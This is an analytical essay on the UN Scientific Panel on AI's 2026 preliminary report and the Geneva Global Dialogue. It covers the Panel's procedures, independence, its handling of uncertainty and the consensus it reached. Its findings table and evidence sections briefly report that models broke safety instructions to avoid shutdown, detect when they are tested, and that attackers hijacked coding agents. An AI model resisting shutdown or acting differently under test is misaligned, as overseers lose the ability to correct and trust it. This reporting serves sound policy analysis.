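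In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists could avoid this problem by reporting the probability and leaving the threshold to whoever makes the decision. This is good advice for the Panel and fits the division between evidence and direction well. But it does not remove the problem entirely because, as Rudner had already pointed out, a scientist who reports 20% has accepted that 20% is the right figure.

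In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas identifies similar judgements at earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxin and cancer in laboratory rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer, and every borderline call risked either a false alarm or a missed danger. Someone who tests AI agents faces the same difficulty when an agent carries on after an instruction to stop, because it may have resisted the instruction or misread it. The Panel relies on published studies in which other people have already made these judgements. In her later work, Douglas argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but cannot replace evidence.

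Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and told the Dialogue that the Panel's most contested findings had "demanded the most evidence". The Panel therefore asks for more evidence when its members disagree more, whereas in the calculation above the threshold depends on the harm each error would do. A danger that is both disputed and catastrophic may need more evidence than it should. The practice probably reduces false alarms, which helps the Panel keep the trust of governments, but they should know that it also makes missed dangers more likely.

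Cautious wording also makes risks harder to judge. In the United Nations report, the Panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in two. A government that wants to apply its own risk threshold needs at least a rough range of probabilities, where researchers can defend one.

### Evidence that comes too late

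The Panel's remark that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on is a claim about timing. It becomes direction, a call to act early, only when someone adds that acting too late would be worse than acting on a mistake. The Panel notes that mistakes with AI are not always reversible, and this applies both to acting too late and to acting wrongly. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A government can repeal a bad law, but patients who went without a useful diagnostic tool while the law was in force do not get that time back.

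In Geneva, Ressa asked ministers not to "wait for certainty that will not arrive in time to matter". She is right that a government that waits for certainty may never act, but this does not settle how much certainty is enough. Bengio came closer to an answer at the United Nations briefing, where he said decision-makers need robust choices, meaning ones that hold up whichever way AI develops. This advice is sensible but cautious. Government B in the earlier example would probably pause if it followed this advice, even though the pause costs it more than the expected loss at the midpoint.

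Bengio was more even-handed about jobs. He said that studies of employment take a year or two and that AI systems keep improving in the meantime. He thought governments should consider that the small effects on young workers might be early signs of real trouble, but shouldn't base all their plans on that possibility.

Finlay went further than either of them, calling for "precautionary action based on the advice of independent experts over time" for the most severe risks and the most vulnerable groups, such as children. As co-chair of a Dialogue session, she was entitled to propose whom to protect first.

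The Panel can help with timing and still keep to its rule. Suppose a law on AI agents takes two years to pass. If the doubling time of four to seven months holds, agents will be able to complete software tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as those they could complete when drafting began. A government can use this estimate to decide, without a recommendation from the Panel, whether it needs a faster procedure or a law that does not depend on what agents can do today.

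### Bengio's speech in Geneva

At the opening session, Bengio moved from evidence to direction within a few minutes. According to the UN transcript, he told delegates that the report made no specific policy recommendations and that making them would be the delegates' role. He then said that commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the direction and speed of AI development, and that the public lacks appropriate guardrails. "In my opinion, this path is seriously dangerous," he said. He wanted member states and the public to wake up, and said "we need to correct the current trajectory".

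The remark about commercial and geopolitical interests is a factual claim, but it goes further than the Panel's finding that a few companies and countries dominate AI. The remark about guardrails is close to what the Panel found. The word "dangerous" combines a judgement of how likely and severe the harm is with a view that people should not accept it. The call to correct the trajectory is a recommendation, though it names no measure.

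He did not break the letter of the rule, which covers the report. He also marked his view as an opinion, and Panel members serve in their personal capacity. But he was on stage as Co-Chair to present the report, so a delegate who rejected the opinion had a reason to distrust the findings. He had warned of this danger at a press briefing five days earlier, when he said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. Ressa was more careful at that briefing, saying she was "speaking not as a panel chair" before telling reporters that they would have to take the matter to the public if governments failed to act.

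A completely neutral speech might have misled delegates in another way. If a scientist believes a danger is serious but describes it in the tone of a routine update, listeners will reasonably conclude that it is minor. The Panel also cannot control how others present its work. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026) summarised the report for UN News under a headline about why the world needs to act now.

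### Laying out the choices

At the briefing on 1 July, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse AI models before release. Bengio replied, correctly, that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, but his answer told the reporter little.

Roger Pielke Jr. (2007), a political scientist, describes a more useful kind of answer in *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate narrows the choice by arguing for one option, while an honest broker widens or at least clarifies the range of options and leaves the decision to others. An honest broker could have told the reporter that companies might test their own models, national institutes might do it, or governments might set up an international body, and then explained what researchers know about the cost and reliability of each. This answer would provide the "options" that Ressa promised, and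 the rule does not forbid it.

Pielke worries most about people who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. By that standard, Bengio's openly stated opinion is less of a problem than calling a particular shift in governance "required" in a consensus report. Pielke also accepts that information alone is enough when everyone shares an aim, as when a tornado is approaching. If an agent were attacking a hospital's network, people would need only to know how to stop it, but they would still disagree about how much time and money to spend on having humans approve everything agents do.

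An honest broker's list of options is never complete, and someone has to choose what goes on it. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired an IPCC working group, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch try to deal with this in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They doubt that governments can fix their aims first and then ask experts for the means, because people often change an aim when they learn the consequences of pursuing it. They propose that assessments compare whole policy pathways, each with its aims, means, side effects and value assumptions. Governments and the public can then revise their aims, and the experts can assess the new pathways.

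For AI agents, one pathway could require a person to approve every irreversible action, on the assumption that preventing harm matters more than speed. One side effect could be that tired reviewers approve whatever they see, and the Panel writes that a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve outcomes. Another pathway could let agents act freely and make their operators pay for any damage. This puts more weight on innovation, but it works only if courts can trace an action to an operator, and the Panel warns that agents can cause harm without an identifiable human in the loop. After seeing both pathways, a government that wanted a person to approve everything might decide to require approval only for the actions with the highest stakes.

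A proposal can favor one course of action even when it is called a pathway. At the United Nations session on safety, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, presented "pathways" for making national approaches to AI compatible. He said he chose the word deliberately because these were not prescriptive recommendations. As an example, he suggested linking the test environments in which regulators in different countries supervise new AI applications. He described the benefits but gave no drawbacks or alternatives. That is understandable in a short speech, but an assessment would need both.

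The method is demanding for a panel that wrote its first report in about six weeks. There is so little evidence on which governance instruments work that many of the consequences in each pathway would be educated guesses. The Panel could first try the method on two or three pathways in its planned thematic brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness.

Bengio's clean separation of truth from preferences does not hold, because the Panel has to make value judgements when it chooses topics, decides when to warn and picks criteria for a comparison. The Panel and governments can still divide responsibility. The Panel is responsible for the soundness of its findings and for stating the assumptions behind them, while governments are responsible for the aims they pursue and the risks they accept. A government that dislikes an assumption can then ask what would follow from a different one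 without rejecting the evidence. This works only if the Panel says openly where it made its own judgements, which it has not yet done for phrases such as "demands action".

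## How the Panel produces its assessments

Governments can trust the Panel's judgements more easily if they can see how it made them. The UN has explained fairly well how it chose the 40 members, but the Panel has published much less about how they select evidence, settle disagreements and check drafts.

### How the UN chose 40 experts

The open call in autumn 2025 sought specialists in core AI research (including AI safety), applied fields such as health and climate, and related subjects such as ethics and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. More than 2,600 people applied, or about 65 for each place.

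Three UN organisations then reviewed the candidates: ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called this review independent. It may have been independent of governments, but according to the United Nations FAQ, the same three organisations now help run the Panel's secretariat. Reviewers looked for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, a balance of regions and genders, and candidates from both developed and developing countries. The FAQ does not explain how they weighed these criteria or how much a government nomination helped.

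IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that Guterres announced his list of 40 candidates on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly appointed all of them about a week later. The Panel has 40 seats, so states had no other candidates to choose from. This made it harder for them to bargain over individual seats, but it gave the Secretary-General and his staff most of the say over who assesses AI. All 40 terms end on the same day in February 2029, so the whole membership could change at once.

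The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most the founding resolution allows. This cap prevents China and the United States, whose companies build almost all leading models, from dominating the Panel. It may also exclude the best-qualified person for a technical question because two compatriots already have seats. The cap is based on nationality, not place of work, so a Kenyan researcher at a Californian company would not count toward the American limit.

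### From first meeting to publication

After the members elected Bengio and Ressa as Co-Chairs on 3 March, the Panel had to develop its own working methods. Oweke explains in his Council on Foreign Relations article that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. The Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs therefore had to write the rules while running the Panel.

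The process took about three months, including roughly six weeks of writing. According to the United Nations report, the members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 virtual meetings. The in-person meeting was in Madrid in April, according to the Panel's UN home page. Working groups handled particular subjects, such as Korhonen's group on culture and individual flourishing, but the report does not list the groups or their members.

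The members had help with the text. Three editors from the United Nations University supported the drafting and answered to the Panel, not the UN, on content. Nine rapporteurs came from five other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, and the report states no such rule for them. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says several members of its community also contributed. Such help isn't suspicious in a project this large, but readers can't tell who wrote which parts.

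Nobody outside the Panel had to approve the findings. The United Nations FAQ rules out any UN review or approval, and the Panel's own account of the process mentions no outside peer review. It describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step. A careful outside reader might have caught some small errors:

- In the executive summary, the Panel writes that self-driving chemistry labs increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In the main text, it is the flow of data that grew tenfold, and more data does not always mean more discoveries.
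- The summary gives over 60% as the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945. The main text gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940.
- The Panel describes a 1,000% surge in security fixes for the Firefox browser. Its own figures, from 20–30 a month to 423, imply a rise of at least 1,300%.

None of these mistakes changes a main conclusion. But the page where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the report initially offered the summary in six languages and the full text only in English and French. A delegate who reads neither English nor French would have had only the summary, which is less careful than the full text.

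The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The Panel does not say how many members make a broad consensus or whether it ever votes. It describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

The Panel's preliminary report contains no rules of procedure or conflict-of-interest policy. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the report a week after the launch in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They found no declarations of members' interests, no explanation of how the Panel ranked its topics and no procedure for handling minority views. Dignum sat on the UN Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea of one.

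The EU's scientific panel, which supports its AI law, has clearer rules than the UN Panel. Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the experts adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, including rules on voting, and review them at least every two years. But the panel's secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to them. The UN Panel has more freedom to set its own methods, so it is odd that it has disclosed so few of them.

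### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Panel members are UN "experts on mission", a status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, which would include an employer. This protects members against open pressure but less against unspoken pressure. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists government among the members' backgrounds, and someone who expects to return to a ministry would know without being told which findings its officials would dislike.

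Governments cannot edit the report either, or remove findings that embarrass them, because the Global North blocked even the modest guiding link that developing countries had wanted. But no government has endorsed the findings, so any of them can dismiss the report without contradicting itself.

States still have some influence over the Panel through its schedule. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel does not control this schedule and has to deliver in time for the Dialogue. In 2026 the deadline probably prevented an outside review. The Panel also writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments could use this offer to gain some of the influence over its agenda that the negotiators did not give them.

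The Panel is less protected from companies. By Oweke's count in June 2026, four of the Panel's 40 members had their main jobs at large US technology firms. The founding resolution allows at most two members with the same affiliation but sets no limit for the industry as a whole, so in theory 20 companies could fill every seat.

Members must also disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The FAQ does not explain who reads these disclosures, or whether members must leave the room when colleagues discuss their employers. Other bodies have clearer rules, as Tucker and colleagues show. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Publishing the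 Panel's disclosures would reduce members' privacy and might put off a few candidates, but it seems justified because the Panel assesses some of its members' employers.

The European Union goes further and wants its panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This removes the conflict of interest, but it also keeps out people who know how companies train and test their models. It is hard to judge how much that knowledge helps the UN Panel, since employers may forbid their staff to share it.

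Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own role to administration and logistics, according to Oweke, who describes UN agencies fighting over mandates because donor money is shrinking. Governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office coordinates it anyway, under Amandeep Singh Gill, the special envoy who suggested at the first Dialogue ways to link national AI rules. The Panel therefore relies for support on an official with his own policy aims.

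The FAQ states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and there is no evidence that it did. Still, a few passages in the report suit the UN. The Panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk, and it suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed, may help countries that lack computing power. The members may well believe all of this, but it would be easier to convince a sceptic that they do if the secretariat were outside the UN.

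Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder founded with technology wealth, gave the Panel money and in-kind support during its first months. This voluntary funding got the work started quickly, but the Panel has not published the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a pooled fund, so that no donor's money can be linked to a particular output.

### What the Preliminary Report found

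The Panel released the report on 1 July 2026 and divided its findings into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treats the harms of existing systems thinly. This is only partly fair, because five of the eight main findings that come before the seven domains concern matters such as neglected languages, unequal access, disinformation and children's rights. But Tucker and colleagues are right that nobody outside the Panel can tell how it ranked its topics.

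The Panel's central warning on safety is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Several of the figures behind this warning come from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete; Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse.

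| Finding | Figures in the report | Origin of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete ever longer software tasks | Doubling time of 6.6 months, or 4.6 months since October 2024 | METR's tests, which Epoch AI analysed |
| AI agents can do AI research tasks | Better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours; success falls on eight-hour tasks | A benchmark of research engineering tasks |
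| AI can reproduce known software flaws | 83.1% of 1,507 tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier | An academic benchmark; the Panel gives no reference for the scores |
| AI speeds up the search for new flaws | 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, against 20–30 a month in 2025 | Mozilla |
| Attackers can hijack coding agents | Up to 84% of attempts succeeded | Tests on widely used coding agents |
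| Models break safety instructions to avoid a shutdown | No rate | Laboratory tests |
| Offenders use AI to make images of child abuse | More than 8,000 images and videos in 2025 | Internet Watch Foundation |

The evidence is firmest on cybersecurity. A software flaw either exists or doesn't, and the same skill helps people repair software or attack it, so the Panel can describe the capability without guessing at anyone's intentions. The "up to 84%" figure needs more care because it is the highest rate in the tests, not a typical one.

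The Panel's evidence on control is weaker than its wording suggests. It cites no study where it writes that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. When it writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, it cites a theoretical paper from 2015, which is older than today's language models. It has newer sources for related problems, such as a 2025 paper which found that models can often detect when someone is testing them. The claim about control may well be correct, but it is one of the most serious in the report, and the references would give a government little help in checking it.

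### How the Panel expresses doubt

The Panel expresses uncertainty with ordinary words such as "may" and "could", rather than a fixed scale in which a word such as "likely" stands for a range of probabilities. A section near the end of the report lists areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the global supply chain for AI, AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and how well governance instruments work.

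The list also covers the use of AI by criminals or terrorists to make biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise this takes, but the Panel writes that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The executive summary omits that caveat when it gives misuse of biotechnology by novices as an example of how the gap between capabilities and safeguards may lead to catastrophe. A minister who reads only the summary will think the risk is better established than the Panel does.

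The chapter on economics is much better. The Panel sets out forecasts ranging from a total gain in productivity of under 1% over ten years to an economy roughly ten times as large if machines take over nearly all tasks. It then reports a survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, whose median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. According to the Panel, most of the disagreement among these experts comes from how they expect labour markets to absorb AI, and little from whether they expect AI to advance.

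That chapter gives the range, the middle of it and the reason for the spread. The report has nothing similar for loss of control or large-scale cyberattacks. Surveys of expert opinion on such risks are a poor substitute for measurement, but the Panel used a survey about the economy in 2030, which has the same weakness.

The Panel reports disagreements between studies. For example, young American workers in jobs highly exposed to AI have seen relative declines in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show effects close to zero. The Panel does not report any disagreement among its own 40 members, although it describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement.

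### Evidence that companies hold

Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The Panel writes that companies largely design the methods used to test their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The Panel cannot change this because it has no power to inspect models or demand documents.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of criticising this dependence and then relying on the same evidence for its claims about capabilities. They cite the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete. This is not the best example because METR, which measures it, is not a developer, though it depends on companies for early access to unreleased models.

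A better example is the Panel's account of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In tests of advanced models such as Mythos, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in code that automated tools had run 5 million times without detecting it. The Panel's sources for this episode include an announcement by Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in impressive results.

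This evidence is still fairly good, because outsiders can check it. The software's maintainers can confirm that the flaw exists, and Mozilla's count of fixes is partial confirmation from outside the company. A company's claim that its model is safe is much harder to check. If the company reports that the model never resisted a shutdown in testing, an outsider has to know which tests the company ran, how often, and whether the model had detected that it was being tested. Outsiders can also examine a closed model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but only if the company gives them deeper access. So the Panel can use companies' published claims about capabilities with moderate confidence, but should be much warier of their claims about safety.

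Test scores should be read with some caution, whoever reports them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel explains that models may have memorised answers available online, and that more and more tests are too easy to distinguish very capable models from even better ones.

The Panel also takes several findings from an earlier synthesis, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), including its remark that policymakers need evidence before the evidence exists and its warning that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. That report is a respectable source, with more than 100 contributing experts, but two Panel members worked on it, Bengio as chair and Ravindran as a contributor. A government that sees the same finding in both reports should not count it as two independent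 confirmations.

The Panel could at least say where the evidence for each important finding came from. That would take up space and might annoy some companies, but it would not require new access.

### What consensus does to the findings

Suppose that 10 of the 40 members put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 20 put it at 5% and 10 put it at 20%. If everyone has to agree, the Panel can write that the chance is at least 1%. If agreement from three-quarters is enough, it can write that the chance is at least 5%. The average of their estimates is 7.75%, and a quarter of the members put the chance at 20 times the figure in the unanimous statement.

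All 40 could also agree that the chance is at most 20%. Requiring consensus therefore makes the report vague, but it makes the report too mild only if the Panel publishes the lower end of the range and leaves out the upper end. The usual way to get everyone to sign is to write that the disaster "may" happen, which is true whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

Ressa described the report as a floor for the members' concern, which fits a text that every member accepts in full. The Panel's rule requires less agreement than that. In the example, the Panel would publish "at least 5%" with a broad consensus of three-quarters, even though ten members think 1% is right, and the finding would exceed those members' level of concern. Without knowing how much agreement the Panel requires, readers cannot tell whether a given sentence states the least that members believe or something closer to the middle of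 their views.

There is good evidence from climate science that expert assessments can lean towards caution. In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with what happened later and concluded that scientists had understated important changes more often than they had exaggerated them. One of their cases was sea level rise. The IPCC's main projections in 2007 left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not yet model them well. The omission was defensible, but it made the projected rise lower than many experts feared. Brysse and colleagues call this habit "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand stronger evidence for dramatic claims than for other claims.

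Ressa described something similar when she remarked that the most contested findings had demanded the most evidence. But the parallel with climate science is far from exact, because few companies profit from exaggerating how fast the ice is melting, whereas an AI company may gain customers and investors if people think its models are extremely capable. In the same report, an AI panel could understate risks out of caution and overstate capabilities because it trusts company figures. The Panel writes of "foundational threats to democratic society", so its caution shows more in the lack of probabilities than in its tone.

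Broad consensus also makes a finding hard for any government to dismiss as the view of a rival, because the Panel's members include citizens of China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. The Panel would lose this benefit if it published 40 separate opinions.

The Panel could keep most of the benefit and still show the disagreement. Tucker and colleagues recommend setting out competing scientific views in wording that makes the strength of the evidence clear. The Panel could also collect members' estimates anonymously and publish the spread, as in the economic survey it cites. Each government might pick the end of the range it prefers, but governments can also interpret the word "may" as they prefer. With a published range, they would at least have to name the number they are using.

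### Thematic briefs and the 2027 report

The Panel calls its first report preliminary and plans to keep updating it. In July 2026 it announced thematic briefs on AI and the environment, child safety, and governance instruments and how to evaluate them. It also mentioned possible briefs on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The list is open to additions, but it includes nothing on the control of AI agents or on cyberattacks, the two subjects where the Panel describes the fastest change.

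Briefs on those subjects would be useful because the Panel warns in its first report that its results on AI research tasks predate the best current systems, and so show only the minimum that agents can do. But Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A quick brief on a disputed danger would therefore be the least checked and the most likely to be attacked politically, so at least a short outside review would be worth the delay.

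The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in May (United Nations, 2026). The Panel has about ten months between the two Dialogues, compared with three for its first report. That should be enough time to have outside experts read a draft and to publish the rules its members used to agree on the report.

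## How the Dialogue arrives at shared positions

Governments negotiated no text at the first Dialogue. The two Co-Chairs collected views for six months, listened to two days of speeches and discussion in Geneva, and wrote down where they thought people agreed. In 2027 governments will have to agree on some of the wording themselves.

### Consultations and the choice of topics

The first Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They began consulting in January 2026 through regional, thematic and online meetings, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The submission form listed the seven themes in the founding resolution. Respondents selected from the list and explained their choice in up to 300 words, as the submission from the Centre for Communication Governance (2026), a research centre in Delhi, shows.

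*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release on EIN Presswire, reports that governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, with transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranking high. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

The ranking is a rough guide at best, because respondents chose to write in and the press release gives no margins between priorities. A government that put capacity first may have put safety a close second. It may even want capacity in order to improve safety, since a ministry with no staff who can test an AI system has to rely on the developer's claims.

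The Co-Chairs compressed the seven themes into four clusters, which the United Nations set out before the meeting.

| Cluster | Themes from the founding resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in capacity; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility of governance approaches |
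| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

This grouping was partly diplomatic. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University writes that the Co-Chairs designed the clusters carefully to keep all member states on board. Because safety shared a session with the compatibility of national rules, speakers there spent much of their time on how those rules fit together and less on how safe a system has to be. Human oversight was part of the human rights session, although an engineer would probably treat the ability to stop an AI agent as a safety issue.

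Each cluster had its own co-chairs, and both governments and stakeholders could apply for the role. Governments had to propose a minister or someone of similar rank. The co-chairs for the safety session were Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI.

### Two days in Geneva

On the first morning, the United Nations timetable set aside one hour for the Panel's report, two hours for statements by governments and one hour for stakeholders. The sessions on opportunities and AI divides then ran at the same time, so a delegation of one person had to miss one of them. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists another 90 minutes for government statements on the second afternoon. Governments and stakeholders then met in a joint session, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", to draw out the main messages.

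Governments therefore shared three and a half hours of plenary time, enough for each of the 163 delegations to speak for about 77 seconds.

Sources disagree about how many people attended. Tammsaar told reporters on the opening day that there were more than 4,000 participants and 1,800 "entities" (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counted over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries (*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). CADE's September report on the publication of the Co-Chairs' summary gave more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations.

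None of these sources explains its counting method. The higher figures may include everybody who registered and the lower ones only those who attended. That would fit the safety session, where several speakers did not appear when the chairs called them. The lower figures are safer to use, and the UN's page for the Dialogue also gives 163 countries. On that count, at least 30 of the UN's 193 member states sent no delegation.

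In the safety session, governments and stakeholders spoke in turn from a list that organisers had compiled through online registration. This gave a non-profit group roughly the same chance to speak as a state, which is unusual at the UN. The format also left little room for argument. Panellists had three minutes each, and the organisers switched off microphones when a speaker's time ran out. The United Nations transcript shows the representative of the Universal Postal Union being cut off just as he began to explain what his organisation was doing about AI. Halfway through, the organisers asked everyone to find a stranger and spend four minutes choosing one priority for the Co-Chairs to report, but then moved on to the next panel without asking anyone for an answer.

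A researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI was allowed to speak but could not get a visa at such short notice, so a colleague delivered her statement and told the session why she was absent.

### What the safety session discussed

Bogantes Zamora opened the session by saying that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people are applying them. Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", meaning that countries would keep their own rules but make a few basic parts compatible. It wanted progress on five parts before the 2027 Dialogue:

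- shared terms
- comparable risk classes
- consistent documentation
- compatible reports of AI incidents
- methods for testing models in many languages

Countries would move at the speed their institutions allow. Eventually they might recognise each other's tests, audits and certificates.

Incident reports are probably the best place to start, because two governments can describe an incident on the same form without agreeing on what to do about it. An adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates told the session that there is no legal duty to report AI failures across borders, so regulators may not hear of a failure abroad before it happens again in their own country. Latvia's developers had a similar problem when they were collecting training data for a multilingual model. They had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network and had no channel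 for warning others.

Agreeing on shared terms is hard because the same word can mean different things in different rules. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys explained that "transparency" in one international standard means that a model's behaviour can be explained, whereas under the EU's AI law it means keeping logs and other evidence. His company tried using an AI model to match up such rules and found that they had to be compared requirement by requirement. Japanese officials, however, found many more similarities than gaps when they compared the G7's framework for AI developers with one from Southeast Asia.

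Risk classes are harder still to agree on, because they involve a judgement about which harms matter. The Emirati adviser pointed out that the EU sorts systems largely by how people use them, while the United States relies more on voluntary rules for particular sectors. Recognising another country's certificates requires the most agreement, because it means accepting the foreign regulator's judgement of how safe a system must be.

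Most speakers favoured interoperability but wanted different things from it. Brazil insisted that it not restrict a state's right to its own rules. A senior EU data protection official wanted basic safety and ethical rules that apply everywhere, as in civil aviation, and a Mexican academic called for legally binding minimum standards. France wanted governments to cooperate on independent evaluation of AI models before release. Costa Rica's proposal would help all of them a little, but it would not settle whether the world needs common rules or only a way to relate national rules to one another.

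### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In it they identify four areas of "emerging convergence", which also appear in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries gain capacity as well as access.
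- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
- Governing AI is beyond any one government, company or institution, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation, including on compatible approaches.

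Hardly any government would object to these statements. Two of them mention capacity, as expected from the governments' submissions. The safety of advanced AI systems has no area of its own, although most of the other groups had ranked safety first. It appears only in the general mention of risks and in the mention of harms to children. In the fourth area, the Co-Chairs support compatible approaches but do not include Costa Rica's five parts or its deadline.

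The agreement on human rights may also be weaker than it appears. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares governments' statements and concludes that the issue divides them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded AI governance in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Silence is not evidence of agreement, but it is only weak evidence of opposition, because a speaker with a minute or two may leave a subject out.

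The Co-Chairs acknowledge that views still differ on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance. The discussions before and during the Dialogue suggest what lies behind those words:

- Scope concerns which problems belong in the UN process at all. Experts from Europe, Canada and Latin America had also seen a need to clarify this, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*.
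- The clearest difference over priorities is between capacity and safety.
- On institutional form, Brazil wanted a central role for the UN in connecting existing initiatives, while France stressed that governments should be able to rely on work already under way at the OECD and the AI summits as well as in UN bodies.

### How much weight a chairs' summary carries

A chairs' summary carries only the authority of the two chairs who write it. Suppose that 100 governments spoke for mandatory incident reports, 10 spoke against and the rest said nothing. The chairs could write that there was broad support and that some delegations disagreed. That summary would be accurate and useful, but none of the 100 governments would have promised anything, and each could later say the chairs had misunderstood its position.

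In a text that governments negotiate by consensus, the 10 opponents would have a veto. The result might be a sentence encouraging voluntary reports "where appropriate". That sentence would reveal less about what governments think, but every government would have accepted it, so a journalist or another state could quote it back to them.

Chairs also have some freedom to favour what they find important. When the UK government summarised the AI Safety Summit it hosted in 2023, it set out to reflect the discussions but also included priorities for the UK. López and Tammsaar had less reason to promote a national agenda because they acted for the General Assembly. But they still decided what counted as convergence, and no vote or survey tested their judgement.

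### Four kinds of direction

A forum that cannot make binding rules can still give direction in several ways. Incident reporting is a convenient example.

| Kind of direction | Example | What the Geneva session produced |
|---|---|---|
| Shared priorities | Governments agree that learning from AI incidents is urgent | Four broad areas, in the Co-Chairs' words |
| Common terms | They agree on what counts as an incident | Proposals from individual speakers |
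| Commitments | Each promises to report serious incidents | No joint commitments |
| Requests to other bodies | They ask a UN agency to design the form | Suggestions from individual speakers |

The Geneva meeting therefore produced a weak form of shared priorities and little else. A reporter asked López about concrete results and whether a child safety pledge was ready for endorsement. López named the coming summary and the AI Partnership Hub, an online platform where governments and others list their AI initiatives, but did not mention the pledge. The hub could help people find partners, but the initiatives on it were already under way, so it does not show that the Dialogue changed anyone's plans.

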